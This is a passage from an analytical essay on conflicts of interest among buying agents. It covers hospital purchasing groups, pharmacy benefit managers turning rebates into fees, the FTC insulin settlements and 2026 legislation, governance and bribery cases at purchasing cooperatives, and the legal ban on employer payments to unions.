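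The complaint that GPOs bargain too hard on price is almost the opposite of the complaint about supplier fees. Both could be true, but of different products. A patented device may have few competitors and a high price, while a dozen companies may be able to make an old drug.

Some GPOs relied on single suppliers. One told GAO that in 2012 it had sole-source contracts for the cancer drug oxaliplatin and the antiviral acyclovir. A vendor said the shortages had led some GPOs to sign as many suppliers as possible, while others kept a few and held them responsible for delivering. One GPO stopped giving sole-source contracts to a company that had failed to meet federal quality standards.

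A second supplier helps prevent shortages only if it has spare capacity. Suppose two factories each supply half the country's need for a drug, and each could increase its output by 25 percent. If one closes, the other can supply only 62.5 percent of that need, which still leaves a serious shortage. Spare capacity costs money, and a hospital that buys on price alone will not pay for it.

Drug shortages also have possible explanations that do not depend on GPOs. Sterile injectables are difficult to make, and contamination can close a production line for months. Hospitals cannot easily see which factories are reliable, so a careful manufacturer has trouble charging more. Competition among many generic producers could also push prices too low. To separate these causes from the effect of GPOs, researchers would need to compare how often similar drugs ran short under different kinds of GPO contract.

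In February 2024 the FTC and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked for public comments on whether GPOs and drug wholesalers were contributing to generic drug shortages (AHA, *FTC, HHS seek comment on generic drug shortages and competition*). The request covered market concentration and contracting practices. It has led to no known enforcement action against a GPO.

### Antitrust limits on joint buying

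Antitrust law also limits how hospitals may buy together. Under the 1996 guidelines, enforcers generally did not challenge a purchasing group if its purchases made up less than 35 percent of a product's sales and cost each member less than 20 percent of its revenue. The second limit existed because competitors that share most of their costs can more easily coordinate the prices they charge.

A buying group can help retailers collude to raise prices. Research by Doyle and Han, which Sokol posted on a competition-law blog, describes retailers that agree through their group to pay suppliers more. The higher cost leads them all to charge customers more, and the suppliers then refund the extra money to the retailers. A retailer could cheat by buying more cheaply elsewhere, but exclusive contracts and minimum purchase requirements make that harder.

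Neither limit dealt with excluded suppliers. Bloch and colleagues nevertheless used the 35 percent figure to argue that no GPO was large enough for its contracts to give a supplier market power. That conclusion does not follow if the same supplier has contracts with several GPOs.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in 2023, so a group that stays below both limits can no longer rely on them for protection. Vizient, the largest GPO, may be above the first limit anyway. The court in the Endure case put its share of the GPO market at 53 percent, and figures presented to the court showed that GPOs handled about 72 percent of hospital purchases. If Vizient's members buy through it at the average rate, it handles about 38 percent of what hospitals buy.

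## Pharmacy benefit managers: payments kept outside the promise to pass on rebates

A pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) runs drug coverage for employers, insurers and public programs. It negotiates discounts with drugmakers, decides which drugs go on a plan's formulary, or list of covered drugs, and sets how much pharmacies receive for dispensing them. Employers and insurers have the same role as hospitals in a GPO, but patients also pay part of the price at the pharmacy counter. Three PBMs, CVS Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, together managed 79 percent of American prescription claims in 2023, according to KFF's *What to Know About Pharmacy Benefit Managers (PBMs)* (2025). Each belongs to a group that also owns a large health insurer.

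A PBM collects fees from its clients and rebates from drugmakers, which usually pay them in return for a better place on the formulary. The PBM may keep a share of the rebates. It can also charge an employer $30 for a generic drug, pay the pharmacy $20 and keep the other $10, a practice the industry calls spread pricing.

### How a $100 drug can beat a $45 one

Suppose two drugs work equally well. One has a list price of $100, and its maker pays a $50 rebate. The other has a list price of $45 and no rebate. The PBM keeps 10 percent of rebates, and patients pay 20 percent of the list price.

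| | $100 drug with a $50 rebate | $45 drug with no rebate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient pays | $20 | $9 |
| Employer pays, after its share of the rebate | $35 | $36 |
| PBM keeps | $5 | $0 |
| Drugmaker keeps | $50 | $45 |

The first drug costs the patient and the employer $55 together, and the second costs them $45, but the PBM earns money only on the first. The employer has little reason to object, because the first drug costs it a dollar less, although the patient pays $11 more. A patient who hasn't yet met the plan's deductible, the amount people must spend before coverage starts, would pay the full $100, and the employer would collect $45 on a prescription it had paid nothing towards.

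KFF points out that employers and insurers can use rebates to lower premiums. When they do, the people who need the drug subsidize the coverage of those who don't.

High list prices are also a poor benchmark for savings. If savings are measured against list price, the PBM has cut the cost of the first drug by half and the cost of the second not at all. If the first drugmaker raises its list price to $120 and its rebate to $70, it still keeps $50, but the reported saving rises to 58 percent. The PBM's share rises from $5 to $7 and the patient's payment from $20 to $24, while the employer's cost falls to $33. Contracts that guarantee the employer a certain amount of rebates add to the problem, because a PBM that has promised $40 per prescription would fall $40 short every time it supplied the cheaper drug.

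Mariana Socal, a health policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, found formularies with this kind of waste at two large employers. In *Profits Over Patients*, Socal (2026) told a House subcommittee that replacing the costly drugs with cheaper ones of similar medical value saved 15 percent after rebates. Two employers are a small sample, and Socal works with employer organizations, but the figure accounts for the lost rebates, which a comparison of list prices would leave out.

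### How a rebate becomes a fee

Employers began to demand that PBMs hand over 100 percent of the rebates, and the PBMs largely agreed. Around the same time, their parent companies set up purchasing organizations to deal with the drugmakers. Cigna, which owns Express Scripts, established Ascent Health Services in Switzerland in 2019. Zinc Health Services began working for CVS Caremark in 2020, and Optum created Emisar Pharma Services in 2021. Hunterbrook Media's investigation *Bullshit* gives the most detailed account of the three, drawing on contracts, former executives and visits to the organizations' offices.

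Suppose a drugmaker still pays $50 on the $100 drug. The money can now move like this:

1. The drugmaker pays the $50 to the PBM's GPO. Their contract labels $45 of it a rebate and $5 a fee for administration or data.
2. The GPO passes the $45 to the PBM.
3. The PBM passes the whole $45 to the employer, as it promised.
4. The GPO keeps the $5, or pays some of it to the PBM for services.

The employer receives the same $45 as when the PBM openly kept a tenth of the rebate, but the PBM can now truthfully say it passes on every dollar of rebate. According to *Profits Over Patients* (Gelfand, 2026), many employers' contracts mention only rebates, so those employers have no right to audit the fees either. James Gelfand heads the ERISA Industry Committee, which lobbies for large employers, who would receive the money if PBMs passed on the fees.

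The GPO label may also offer legal protection. Hunterbrook Media notes that the exemption for hospital GPO fees could arguably cover these fees too, if the arrangement meets all of the exemption's conditions.

### What the Illinois records show

Outsiders rarely see these payments, but Illinois obtained records of them for its state employees' plan. The state's attorney general investigated drugmakers' payments to Zinc and determined that they were rebates belonging to the state. Without admitting wrongdoing, CVS Caremark paid $45 million to settle claims covering April 2020 to June 2024 (Illinois Governor's Office, *Illinois Recovers $45 Million Settlement from CVS Caremark*, 2025). The state agency manages benefits for nearly 500,000 people. If the plan covered all of them, the settlement comes to about $21 per person per year, too little for any of them to notice.

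Hunterbrook Media got an exhibit from the settlement through a public records request, and CVS sued to limit what the state could release. The exhibit lists, quarter by quarter, what Zinc invoiced drugmakers and how much of that was rebates. The difference came to nearly $49 million from 2020 to 2023 and averaged 8.66 percent of each quarter's invoices. The heading of the column is blacked out, so calling the money "fees" is a plausible inference.

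Hunterbrook Media also infers that Zinc set these charges as a percentage of list prices, because the charges rose and fell with the rebates. That does not follow, since a flat charge per prescription would also rise and fall with the rebates as people filled more or fewer prescriptions.

According to the contracts, Zinc hired CVS to provide personnel, computing and legal support, and to handle much of the paperwork for the rebate agreements. Zinc paid for this with part of the money from drugmakers. So some of the money that left the PBM's books as a fee came back to the same corporate group as payment for services.

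Oklahoma made a similar recovery in September 2025, when Caremark agreed to pay the state more than $32 million over drugmakers' payments that the attorney general said belonged to the plan for state employees (Bloomberg Government's *Caremark to Pay $32 Million in Oklahoma Health Settlement* (2025)).

Neither settlement required a court to decide whether drugmakers would have paid the same money as rebates if the GPOs had not existed. The best evidence comes from people who built them. Steve Miller, who helped create Ascent, told Hunterbrook Media that drugmakers were cutting rebates to pay Ascent more. Kent Rogers, who helped create Emisar, told the New York Times in 2024 that the purpose was to bring in fees that would not have to go to clients. He still defends the arrangement as legal and necessary. He also gave the FTC another reason for it, which could have applied alongside the first: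 the industry feared that a proposed federal rule would make rebates illegal.

A former Zinc executive, speaking anonymously, said that drugmakers paid for data they did not want because they could lose their place on the formulary if they refused. The charge reportedly rose from 0.5 percent to 2 percent. If this account is right, the fee was effectively a rebate, but no document in the published records confirms it.

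Other parts of the investigation are less convincing. Reporters found Zinc's office in Minnesota locked and Emisar's room in Dublin empty, but many employees may work from home, so this is poor evidence of how much work they do. Several of the harshest quotations come from the PBMs' competitors. Hunterbrook Media's affiliated law firm is also working with lawyers who may sue over these payments, which gives it a financial interest in the story.

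### Advisers paid by the PBM

A state can have its attorney general look for missing money, but a private employer usually relies on a consultant or broker. Socal cites a survey of 110 employers in which about 59 percent said a consultant or broker had the most influence on which PBM they chose.

PBMs often pay these advisers. Gelfand described consultants who receive money each time an employee fills a prescription, and brokers who get a bonus when the employer renews with the same PBM. Federal law has required advisers to disclose such payments since 2021, but according to Gelfand, many refuse because, they say, the money isn't tied to a particular client. The employer is then relying on an adviser to watch the PBM while the PBM pays that adviser, which invites the kind of side deal that Tirole analyzed.

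### The insulin case and the Express Scripts order

In September 2024 the FTC sued the three PBMs and their GPOs over insulin. It alleged that they had made drugmakers compete on the size of their rebates instead of the price after rebates, which drove list prices up. The PBMs kept some or all of the extra rebates, along with fees based on the list price, and patients whose payments depended on the list price paid more.

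Express Scripts settled in February 2026. The FTC's *Decision and Order as to Respondents Express Scripts, Inc* runs for ten years and mostly concerns a "standard offering" that the company must make available to every employer and insurer. By January 2027, drugmakers' payments to Express Scripts in connection with this offering, including administrative and data fees, may not depend on a drug's list price, and patients in the offering may not pay more for a drug than its price after rebates. By January 2028, the offering must let patients receive rebates at the pharmacy counter, and it may not include spread pricing or guaranteed rebate amounts.

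With the link to list prices broken, raising the list price from $100 to $120 in the example would no longer earn the PBM anything extra. But the order doesn't require every drugmaker to pay the same fee, and it doesn't limit the fee's size. If the maker of the $100 drug pays a flat $5 per prescription and the maker of the $45 drug pays nothing, Express Scripts still earns more from the first.

A separate clause bars Express Scripts from favoring the version of a drug with the higher list price over one with a lower list price on its standard formularies. It applies only when the same manufacturer sells both versions and the one with the lower list price costs no more after rebates. It would not protect a rival company's $45 drug.

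The order's definition of a rebate leaves out administrative and data fees. If a drugmaker pays $50 as a rebate on the $100 drug, a patient can owe no more than $50. If the drugmaker instead pays $45 as a rebate and $5 as a fee, the limit rises to $55.

Employers can also turn down the standard offering, but they must ask for other terms in writing and acknowledge a letter explaining what their employees would lose. Cigna's own fully insured plans cannot opt out. Some employers will have a reason to turn it down, because under the standard offering they would no longer collect $45 when an employee who hasn't met the deductible fills a prescription. To counter this, the order requires Express Scripts to spend at least $10 million a year for five years promoting the standard offering.

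Employers must also get more information by January 2028, including yearly figures on the cost of each drug, records of individual claims and any payments to their consultants or brokers. By July 2028 Ascent must move its rebate negotiations from Switzerland to the United States and follow the disclosure rules for hospital GPOs. Those rules require a yearly statement to members that provide health care, but Ascent's participants are PBMs, so it is unclear whether an employer would ever see the statement.

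A monitor will check compliance for three years. Express Scripts proposes the candidates and pays the monitor, but FTC officials must approve the choice, and the FTC's chairman can end the monitoring early.

The FTC expects the settlement to save patients up to $7 billion over ten years. Healthcare Dive reported that the J.P. Morgan analyst Lisa Gill called the changes manageable and no larger than those Cigna was already making. Cigna's president, Brian Evanko, told investors that the company expected to earn about as much from each client under a model without rebates as under the existing one. Patients could still pay less at the counter, but Evanko's statement suggests that the PBM's income will come from other sources.

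### The PBMs' defense and the other two cases

The PBMs mainly argue that drugmakers set the prices and PBMs push them down. Their trade association, PCMA, told Hunterbrook Media that GPOs combine purchasing volume to get lower prices, and that smaller PBMs need this bargaining power too. The argument about combining volume is strongest for Ascent, which also negotiates for Prime Therapeutics and Humana's PBM. A competitor says that Emisar works only for Optum, and Optum already had the volume of one of the three largest PBMs.

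PCMA's *Inside PBM Reform* adds that PBM executives have testified to passing on 98 to 100 percent of the rebates they negotiate off list prices. This may well be true, but it doesn't show how much the GPOs keep as fees. According to a study PCMA paid for, PBMs save payers and patients 40 to 50 percent of drug and related medical costs. As with hospital GPOs, a large saving compared with having no agent would not show that the agent passes on everything it should.

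Amy Bricker, a former president of Express Scripts and co-founder of Ascent, argued that ending rebates would not make drugs cheaper, because no drugmaker had ever promised Congress to lower its list prices in return. But Hunterbrook Media found that AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, had told a Senate committee in 2019 that the company would definitely cut its list prices if rebates ended in the commercial market as well. Bricker's wider point still has some merit, because AstraZeneca's promise does not commit other drugmakers.

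Caremark and Zinc settled on similar terms in July 2026. The FTC said the agreement "locks in place" up to $8.5 billion in savings over ten years and could add as much as $4.5 billion from rebates at the pharmacy counter. The phrase "locks in place" suggests that some of the $8.5 billion comes from practices Caremark had already adopted. CVS Health's *CVS Caremark Announces Agreement with FTC* (2026) also presents the settlement as an extension of existing policy.

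In June 2026 the FTC suspended its case against Optum and Emisar to consider a proposed agreement they had signed (FTC, *Order Withdrawing Matter from Adjudication Pursuant to Rule 3.25(c)*, 2026). In late October the agency's case page, *In the Matter of Caremark Rx, LLC*, still listed the matter as pending and showed settlements only with the other two PBMs. The PBMs had sued the FTC in return, but a court dismissed that suit as they moved to settle (Pifer Parduhn, *Court dismisses PBMs' lawsuit against FTC following insulin settlements*, 2026). If the FTC accepts Optum's agreement, no judge will have decided whether the rebate practices were illegal.

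In October 2026, a group of congressional Democrats criticized the first two settlements for including no fines, no repayment to patients and no admission of wrongdoing. NCPA's *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026) reported the criticism with evident approval. NCPA represents independent pharmacies, which have long fought PBMs over how much the PBMs pay them.

### What Congress now requires

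The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, which became law on February 3, 2026, covers these payments more broadly. A PBM that serves private employers must pass on to the plan all rebates, fees, alternative discounts and other remuneration it receives from drugmakers, GPOs or rebate aggregators in connection with the plan's drug use or spending, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The GPO has 45 days after each quarter to pay the PBM, and the PBM has 90 days to pay the plan. Employers can also audit the rebate contracts. The rules apply to plan years beginning in August 2028 or later, which means January 2029 for plans that follow the calendar year (IFEBP).

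The PBM might be able to keep the $5 fee in the example, even though the Act seems to require handing it over. PBMs may still keep "bona fide service fees", and Socal warned that the Act does not clearly define these, or their fair market value, for private employers. Zinc's data charge might qualify if Zinc supplied useful data at a reasonable price. Gelfand said that Congress meant the pass-through rule to cover such fees, but also asked Congress to tell federal departments that it does, which suggests that even the Act's supporters see room for dispute.

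The Act also leaves out plans for state and local government employees, so Illinois and Oklahoma, the two states that recovered money from Caremark, must keep relying on their own contracts and laws.

Congress went further for Medicare drug plans, where from 2028 PBMs may receive only flat fees that reflect the fair market value of their services and do not depend on drug prices or rebates. The Congressional Budget Office expects the PBM provisions as a whole to reduce the federal deficit by about $2.1 billion over ten years. It published no estimate for the rule on passing rebates to employers.

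The Department of Labor had proposed its own rule a few days before the Act passed. The rule would make PBMs disclose their own and their affiliates' earnings, including payments from drugmakers and income from spread pricing, to self-insured employers, which pay their employees' medical bills themselves. Unlike the Act, the proposal would require PBMs only to disclose the rebates they keep, as Foley's *PBM Reform Cheat Sheet* points out. The department took comments until April 15, 2026, and may revise the rule to match the Act.

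### Why the name of the payment matters

When employers claimed the rebates, drugmakers' payments took the form of fees instead. A rule that covers both rebates and fees may shift the money again. Socal warned that PBMs might make up for lost rebates by charging employers higher administrative fees. That would be better in one respect, because employers can compare PBMs' administrative fees before signing a contract.

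A PBM's margin on its own products is harder to spot. Gelfand pointed to "white label" drugs, which a PBM's affiliate buys from a manufacturer and sells under its own brand. If the affiliate buys a drug for $30 and the employer pays $45, the PBM and its affiliate together earn $15 without receiving a rebate or a fee. Own-brand drugs also carried the highest fees in GAO's survey of hospital GPOs.

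In its new contract with Caremark, Illinois tried to prevent relabeling. From July 2024, the contract defined a rebate to include compensation "regardless of how categorized" (Drug Topics, 2024). This wording removes most of the benefit of renaming a payment, but it might not cover the $15 margin, which the affiliate earns by selling a drug.

An auditor can apply the same idea by subtracting what reached the plan from everything the drugmaker paid. In the Illinois exhibit, that subtraction showed a gap of nearly $49 million, even though the state had blacked out the name of the payment. For own-brand drugs, the auditor would also need to know what the affiliate paid the manufacturer.

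## Buying cooperatives: what member ownership prevents and what it does not

When a PBM's affiliate marks up its own-brand drugs, the margin goes to the PBM's owners. A purchasing cooperative can mark up goods in the same way, but its customers own it, so the margin can go back to the people who paid it.

*Cooperatives, Transferable Shares, and a Unified Business Law* (Mikami, 2016) quotes the International Co-operative Alliance's definition, which calls for voluntary membership and democratic control as well as joint ownership. Joining usually costs little. Britain's Co-operative Group, which runs food shops and funeral homes, asked new members to buy one £1 share, according to *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (Myners, 2014). Members earned a point for every pound they spent on food, and their points determined their share of the profit.

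Members elect a board, which hires the managers. Traditionally each member has one vote, however much it buys or invests, but some cooperatives give more votes to bigger buyers.

### What happens to a hidden markup

Suppose a cooperative of hardware shops buys work gloves at $9 a box, spends 20 cents a box on running costs and resells the gloves to its members at $10. A shop that buys 10,000 boxes pays $100,000 and gets $8,000 back at the end of the year. If the managers raise the resale price to $11, the shop pays $110,000 and gets $18,000 back. Either way it ends up paying $92,000, but at the higher price it has to wait for more of its money.

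Let *c* be the price the cooperative pays its supplier, *k* its running costs per box and *r* the resale price. A member's net price per box is

*r* − (*r* − *c* − *k*) = *c* + *k*,

so the resale price makes no difference. An open supplier fee simply lowers *c*, so a cooperative that keeps none of the fee has no reason to choose dearer gloves because they carry a higher one. The same would be true of a hospital-owned GPO that returned all its fees.

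This works only if the whole surplus goes back to the members who paid it. If the cooperative keeps half the surplus to build warehouses, members pay a net $9.60 a box when the resale price is $10 and $10.10 when it is $11. Managers who want to expand then have a reason to raise prices. But cooperatives need to keep some money, because they cannot sell shares on the stock market. Myners points out that the Co-operative Group depended on its surpluses to pay for investment and repay debt.

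A refund based on total spending can also move money between members. Suppose one shop spends $100,000 on gloves, including $10,000 of markup, and another spends $100,000 on paint with no markup. When the cooperative refunds the markup, each shop gets $5,000, so the glove buyer has subsidized the paint buyer.

A refund also cannot recover money that never reaches the cooperative. If an employee of the cooperative takes a bribe to accept a price of $9.50 for gloves, *c* rises by 50 cents, and so does every member's net price.

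### When customers make good owners

In *The Ownership of Enterprise*, Hansmann (1996) offered a general explanation of why customers own some firms while investors own most. An owner has the right to control the firm and receive its profits. Customers, workers, suppliers or lenders of capital could all hold those rights. If group *j* owns the firm, that group bears a cost of ownership, *O*ⱼ, and each group *i* bears a cost of dealing with the firm, *M*ᵢⱼ, such as an inflated price. The most efficient owner is the group for which the total, *O*ⱼ + Σᵢ *M*ᵢⱼ, is lowest.

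Customers gain most from ownership when the firm could otherwise exploit them. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, gives the example of Visa, which Bank of America created and licensed to other banks. Those banks worried that Bank of America could take advantage of them once they had invested in the system, and their resistance limited the system's growth. Bank of America eventually sold Visa to them. In the early twentieth century, American farmers formed cooperatives to make fertilizer because investor-owned producers exploited farmers' inability to judge its quality. Investor-owned firms won the market back once buyers could check the quality, partly because of federal disclosure rules.

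Ownership costs least when members want the same things and can easily monitor the managers. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though selling several would spread their risk. Hansmann thinks this suggests that disagreement among owners is costly. He infers costs from which kinds of firm survive, so his argument depends on the assumption that competition eliminates firms with inefficient ownership. He also acknowledges that it is unclear whether the cost comes mainly from the process of making decisions or from bad decisions.

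American hardware dealers fit the theory well. At one time seven national systems, including Ace Hardware and True Value, sold most of the country's consumer hardware, and each was owned by several thousand local shops. The dealers knew the business, dealt with their wholesaler constantly and lost money if it performed badly. Restaurant franchisees, by contrast, rarely own their fast-food chain. Hansmann suggests this is probably because a chain has to be able to expel a restaurant that damages the brand, and co-owners who expect equal treatment find it hard to punish one another.

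### A wholesaler under its customers' control

The Co-operative Wholesale Society (CWS) is one of the longest-running examples of this kind of ownership. British consumer cooperatives founded it in 1863 to pool their buying, and within a generation it was one of the country's largest businesses. It later became the Co-operative Group.

At first only these retail societies could own CWS. Their votes rose with their purchases, so the societies with the most at stake had the most say. The directors represented businesses that would suffer if CWS bought badly. The societies could also buy from other wholesalers, and Myners argues that this competition kept CWS innovative.

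Member control also had a drawback. British cooperatives' combined share of the food retail market fell from about a fifth in 1950 to little more than 4 percent by 2000. Supermarket chains had centralized their buying and distribution, while local societies guarded their independence and were reluctant to take instructions from CWS. The societies' power to stop CWS's managers from dictating to them also made it difficult for CWS to organize a common response to the chains.

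### Bribes over a supply contract

In 1995 the Co-operative Wholesale Society (CWS) extended a contract with Hobson, one of its food suppliers. The trade magazine The Grocer reported that Allan Green, CWS's chief general manager, and David Chambers, its chief buyer, each later went to prison for three and a half years for corruptly accepting £1 million to favor Hobson. Their lawyers argued that this was a single incident, but the judge said the size of the payments made it worse.

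Andrew Regan, Hobson's chief executive, was acquitted of stealing £2.4 million from the company to fund the bribes. According to The Grocer, Regan blamed a businessman, Ronald Zimet, for paying the bribes through an offshore company and keeping £400,000. Zimet was a key witness for the Serious Fraud Office and had immunity from prosecution. A jury also acquitted Paul Thomas, a solicitor who had acted for Hobson, of helping Green commit the offense. Law Gazette's *Solicitor cleared of corrupt dealings in 1990s Co-op scandal* says the bribes were meant to win favor for a takeover bid, but The Grocer's reports link them to the supply contract, and Regan's bid for CWS came two years later.

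The Co-operative Group also sued Regan, Zimet and the two executives. It alleged that Green and Chambers had committed CWS to an unfavorable agreement, according to Just Food. The Grocer reported that the claim was for £10 million and that Regan settled out of court.

The contract was worth £220 million a year and the extension ran for 30 months, so it covered about £550 million of goods. The two executives' £2 million was less than 0.4 percent of that. If the new terms raised CWS's costs by 1 percent, its members lost £5.5 million. CWS could not have refunded that money to them, because it would already have paid it to Hobson.

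At the time, representatives of the retail societies still held most of the seats on CWS's board. They had the commercial experience and direct interest in good supply terms that Hansmann's theory recommends, but this did not prevent the bribes. Owners who buy from the cooperative have good reason to object to secret payments, but they still need audits or informers to discover them.

### An elected board that could not supervise its managers

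The Co-operative Group nearly collapsed in 2013 after its bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital, and the Group lost £2.5 billion that year. Paul Myners joined the board that December to review how members governed the Group, and resigned as a director after four months.

By then individual shoppers, not retail societies, held most of the votes because of a merger in 2000. The Group had 8.1 million registered members, but they could vote only for local committees, and only about 3 percent did so in 2013. The roughly 600 committee members then chose the regional boards and 15 of the 21 members of the main board.

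A new member needed at least five years to reach the main board. Directors also had to keep their seats on a local committee and a regional board, so some faced an election every year. These rules were partly meant to keep out people who wanted to take over the Group and break it up, as Regan had tried to do in 1997. The same rules left only about 35 people eligible for the 15 seats and made it easier for a few insiders to stay in power, a problem that unions share.

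Myners told Parliament's Treasury Committee that he and the five directors from independent societies were the only board members with any serious business experience. Several directors asked for short summaries of complicated financial matters. One interrupted a discussion of an advertising campaign to ask whether a loaf of bread would cost the same in every shop. A few admitted that they had not known how to stop the managers. Others complained that managers had withheld information from them, but Myners rejected this excuse because it was their job to ask questions.

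The directors also had poor incentives. Those elected by the regions earned between £18,000 and £44,000 from their various posts in 2013, and they had to please their regional colleagues to keep their seats. Ordinary shoppers probably cared more about prices than about regional influence, but they could not vote directly for the board.

Myners relied on interviews and internal documents and did not carry out a forensic investigation. The elected directors also can't have caused the Group's whole decline, because British cooperatives lost most of their market share before these directors gained a majority. The review is more convincing about the years that followed, when the board approved expensive acquisitions that it could not properly assess.

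Myners recommended a board of independent directors and executives, whose appointment every member could vote on. A separate council of about 50 people would represent members and question the board. John Thanassoulis of Warwick Business School objected that without members on the board, the independent directors would be "almost unassailable" (University of Warwick's *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices*). The Group's proposal kept an independent majority but gave members three seats, according to a news report on News Sniffer. Myners called the proposal significant progress.

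Experienced directors may be better at spotting a bad acquisition, but members still need a way to remove them. If only 3 percent of members vote, giving every member a vote won't be enough on its own.

### When a cooperative sells for its members

Dairy Farmers of America sells milk for the farmers who own it, so they want it to get a high price and pass the money on to them. Suppose a cooperative sells milk for $20 per hundred pounds and has costs of $2. It can pay farmers $16 up front and $2 at the end of the year, which gives them the full $18. If it keeps $1 to expand, they get $17.

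A farmer can find out whether $17 is a poor price by asking what another cooperative pays. But if the two cooperatives have agreed to pay the same price, the comparison won't show whether it is poor, and the farmer gains nothing by switching.

Farmers made a similar allegation in *Othart Dairy v DFA* (2023), a class action against DFA and another cooperative, Select Milk Producers. Seven dairies began the case in 2022, according to Dairy Producer's *Southwest Dairy Farmers Win $34 Million Settlement in DFA, Select Antitrust Case*. The dairies accused the cooperatives of coordinating milk prices and sharing confidential information about what they paid farmers in the Southwest.

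DFA agreed to pay $24.5 million and Select $9.9 million, and both denied liability (Co-op News' *Two US dairy co-ops settle milk price-fixing lawsuit*). They also agreed to dissolve their joint marketing agency, stop sharing non-public pay prices with each other and give members clearer information about milk payments (eDairyNews). The court has since given the settlement final approval (MLex's *DFA, Select settlement in US antitrust case over farmer pay*).

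An earlier lawsuit, filed in the Northeast in 2010, accused DFA and an affiliate of colluding with the milk processors Dean Foods and HP Hood to restrict competition for farmers' milk. Dean Foods paid $30 million in 2011, according to the University of Maryland. DFA agreed to pay $50 million in 2014 (Lipkin 2014, *Dairy Co-Op Agrees To Pay $50M To Settle Antitrust Suit*), and a judge later approved the deal.

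These settlements don't prove the allegations, because a defendant may pay to avoid the expense and risk of a trial. Because DFA belongs to its farmers, some of the $24.5 million moved from members across the country to farmers in the Southwest, including DFA's own members there. The ban on sharing pay prices may protect farmers more than the payments do, because it helps keep rival offers independent.

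### Large members and small ones

Honest and capable managers still have to decide how to divide the gains. Schotanus, Telgen and de Boer (2008), in *Unfair allocation of gains under the Equal Price allocation method*, studied groups in which every member pays the same price per item. Members of a cooperative that refunds its surplus in proportion to purchases also all pay the same price, *c* + *k*.

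In their example, three organizations need 35, 15 and 10 items. The price per item for an order of *q* items is 959 × (1 + 1/√*q*), so it falls as the order grows. Together the three order 60 items at 1,083 each.

| Member | Items | Price per item if it buys alone | Total saving at the equal price | Total saving under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 35 | 1,121 | 1,340 | 1,827 |
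| Medium | 15 | 1,207 | 1,857 | 1,666 |
| Small | 10 | 1,262 | 1,795 | 1,499 |

The large member saves the least because it could already get most of the discount by itself. Without it, the other two would pay 1,151 per item, so its purchases save them a total of 1,700. When every member pays the same price, the large member is not compensated for this. The Shapley value, one of the alternatives that Schotanus and colleagues suggest, gives each member the average amount it adds to the group's savings across every sequence in which the members could join. In this example, it would give the large member the biggest saving.

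If every member pays the same price, a member that orders *q* saves an amount proportional to √*q* − *q*/√*T*, where *T* is the group's total order. For a fixed total, the saving is highest for a member that buys 25 percent of it. If one member's order grows while the others stay fixed, its saving peaks when it buys 38 percent of the total. Beyond that, a larger order reduces that member's saving, even though it increases the group's total saving.

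These thresholds depend on how quickly prices fall with volume. Schotanus and colleagues chose a discount close to the average in two studies, but actual discounts varied widely. Members that buy several products may also gain on one what they lose on another, and the model leaves out savings on paperwork.

Whether an equal price is unfair also depends on who deserves the discount. In the example, no member or pair of members could do better by leaving. Small members can argue that a single price is simple and avoids disputes, which matters if disagreement is as harmful as Hansmann believes. But a large member may have better alternatives than those in the model. In GAO's pilot study, large hospitals usually paid less for pacemakers when they negotiated alone.

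The conflict is sharper when members compete for the same customers. Chen and Roma found that group buying helps the smaller of two competing retailers but can hurt the larger one, presumably because its rival gets cheaper supplies. The Co-operative Group pooled its food buying with independent societies, some of which competed with it. Myners noted that directors from those societies might oppose a Group decision to leave a line of business because leaving would weaken the buying power they shared with the Group.

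Voting rules affect who wins such disputes. If each member has one vote, the two smaller members in the example can outvote the large one. If votes are proportional to purchases, the large member has 35 of the 60 votes and can decide alone.

Schotanus and colleagues also suggest keeping the equal price but dividing the group's running costs equally. Suppose those costs come to 600. If members share them by volume, the large member pays 350 and the small one 100, leaving net savings of 990 and 1,695. If each of the three pays 200 instead, the large member saves 1,140 and the small one 1,595. The large member still gains less, but the gap narrows from 705 to 455.

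## Unions: employer payments, sham contracts and the control of leaders

Unlike a hardware shop, which can buy from another wholesaler if it dislikes its cooperative's prices, a worker in a unionized American workplace can't hire a different bargainer. The union that won a majority is the exclusive representative of everyone in the unit. The US Supreme Court has applied this rule strictly. In *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944), it held that an employer could not use contracts with individual workers to limit what the union could bargain for. In *Emporium Capwell* (1975), it ruled against Black employees of a department store who thought their union was too slow to fight discrimination and wanted to bargain with the store themselves.

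Exclusive representation by one union gives workers some of the power that hospitals get by committing to a single supplier. An employer that faced two unions could settle with the weaker one for less and then refuse to offer the other better terms.

Workers can vote a union out only as a group. At least 30 percent of the unit must sign a petition before the National Labor Relations Board will hold a vote, and a contract generally blocks petitions for up to three years, except during a short window near its end. The most a worker can do alone is refuse to pay dues, which is allowed for public employees everywhere and for private employees in about half the states. The union's contract still sets that worker's wages. Workers therefore have to rely mostly on the law and internal votes for the protection a hospital gets from being able to leave its purchasing organization.

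### Why employers may not pay union officials

Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 makes it a crime for an employer to give money or anything else of value to a union that represents its workers, or to that union's officers, and for them to accept it. The maximum sentence for payments over $1,000 is five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that the official did anything in return. The exceptions include benefit funds that the employer and the union manage jointly, and union dues that the employer deducts from wages with the worker's written consent.

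In *Arroyo v. United States* (1959), the Supreme Court said Congress had worried that employers might bribe union officials, that officials might extort money from employers, and that officials might misuse welfare funds they alone controlled.

If unions came under the rule for hospital purchasing groups, a carmaker could pay its workers' union a percentage of payroll, as long as the union told members about it. This fee would rise with the workers' wages, whereas a GPO's fee rises with the prices its members pay. The employer could still bid with the fee, as the glove supplier did, by offering the union a higher percentage in return for a smaller raise. Suppose a company with a $100 million payroll offers either a 5 percent raise and a fee of 1 percent of payroll, or a 3 percent raise and a fee of 2 percent. Under the second offer, the workers get $2 million a year less, the union gets $2.06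 million instead of $1.05 million, and the company saves almost $1 million.

The best reason to treat unions more strictly is that workers can't leave a union as easily as hospitals can leave a GPO. Unions can also fund themselves through dues, while GPO representatives argue that hospitals could not afford to fund their groups directly. These reasons support the ban on employer payments to unions better than the exemption for supplier fees to GPOs. A hospital's freedom to buy elsewhere limits the harm a supplier's fee can do, but doesn't justify the fee.

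### What Fiat Chrysler paid for

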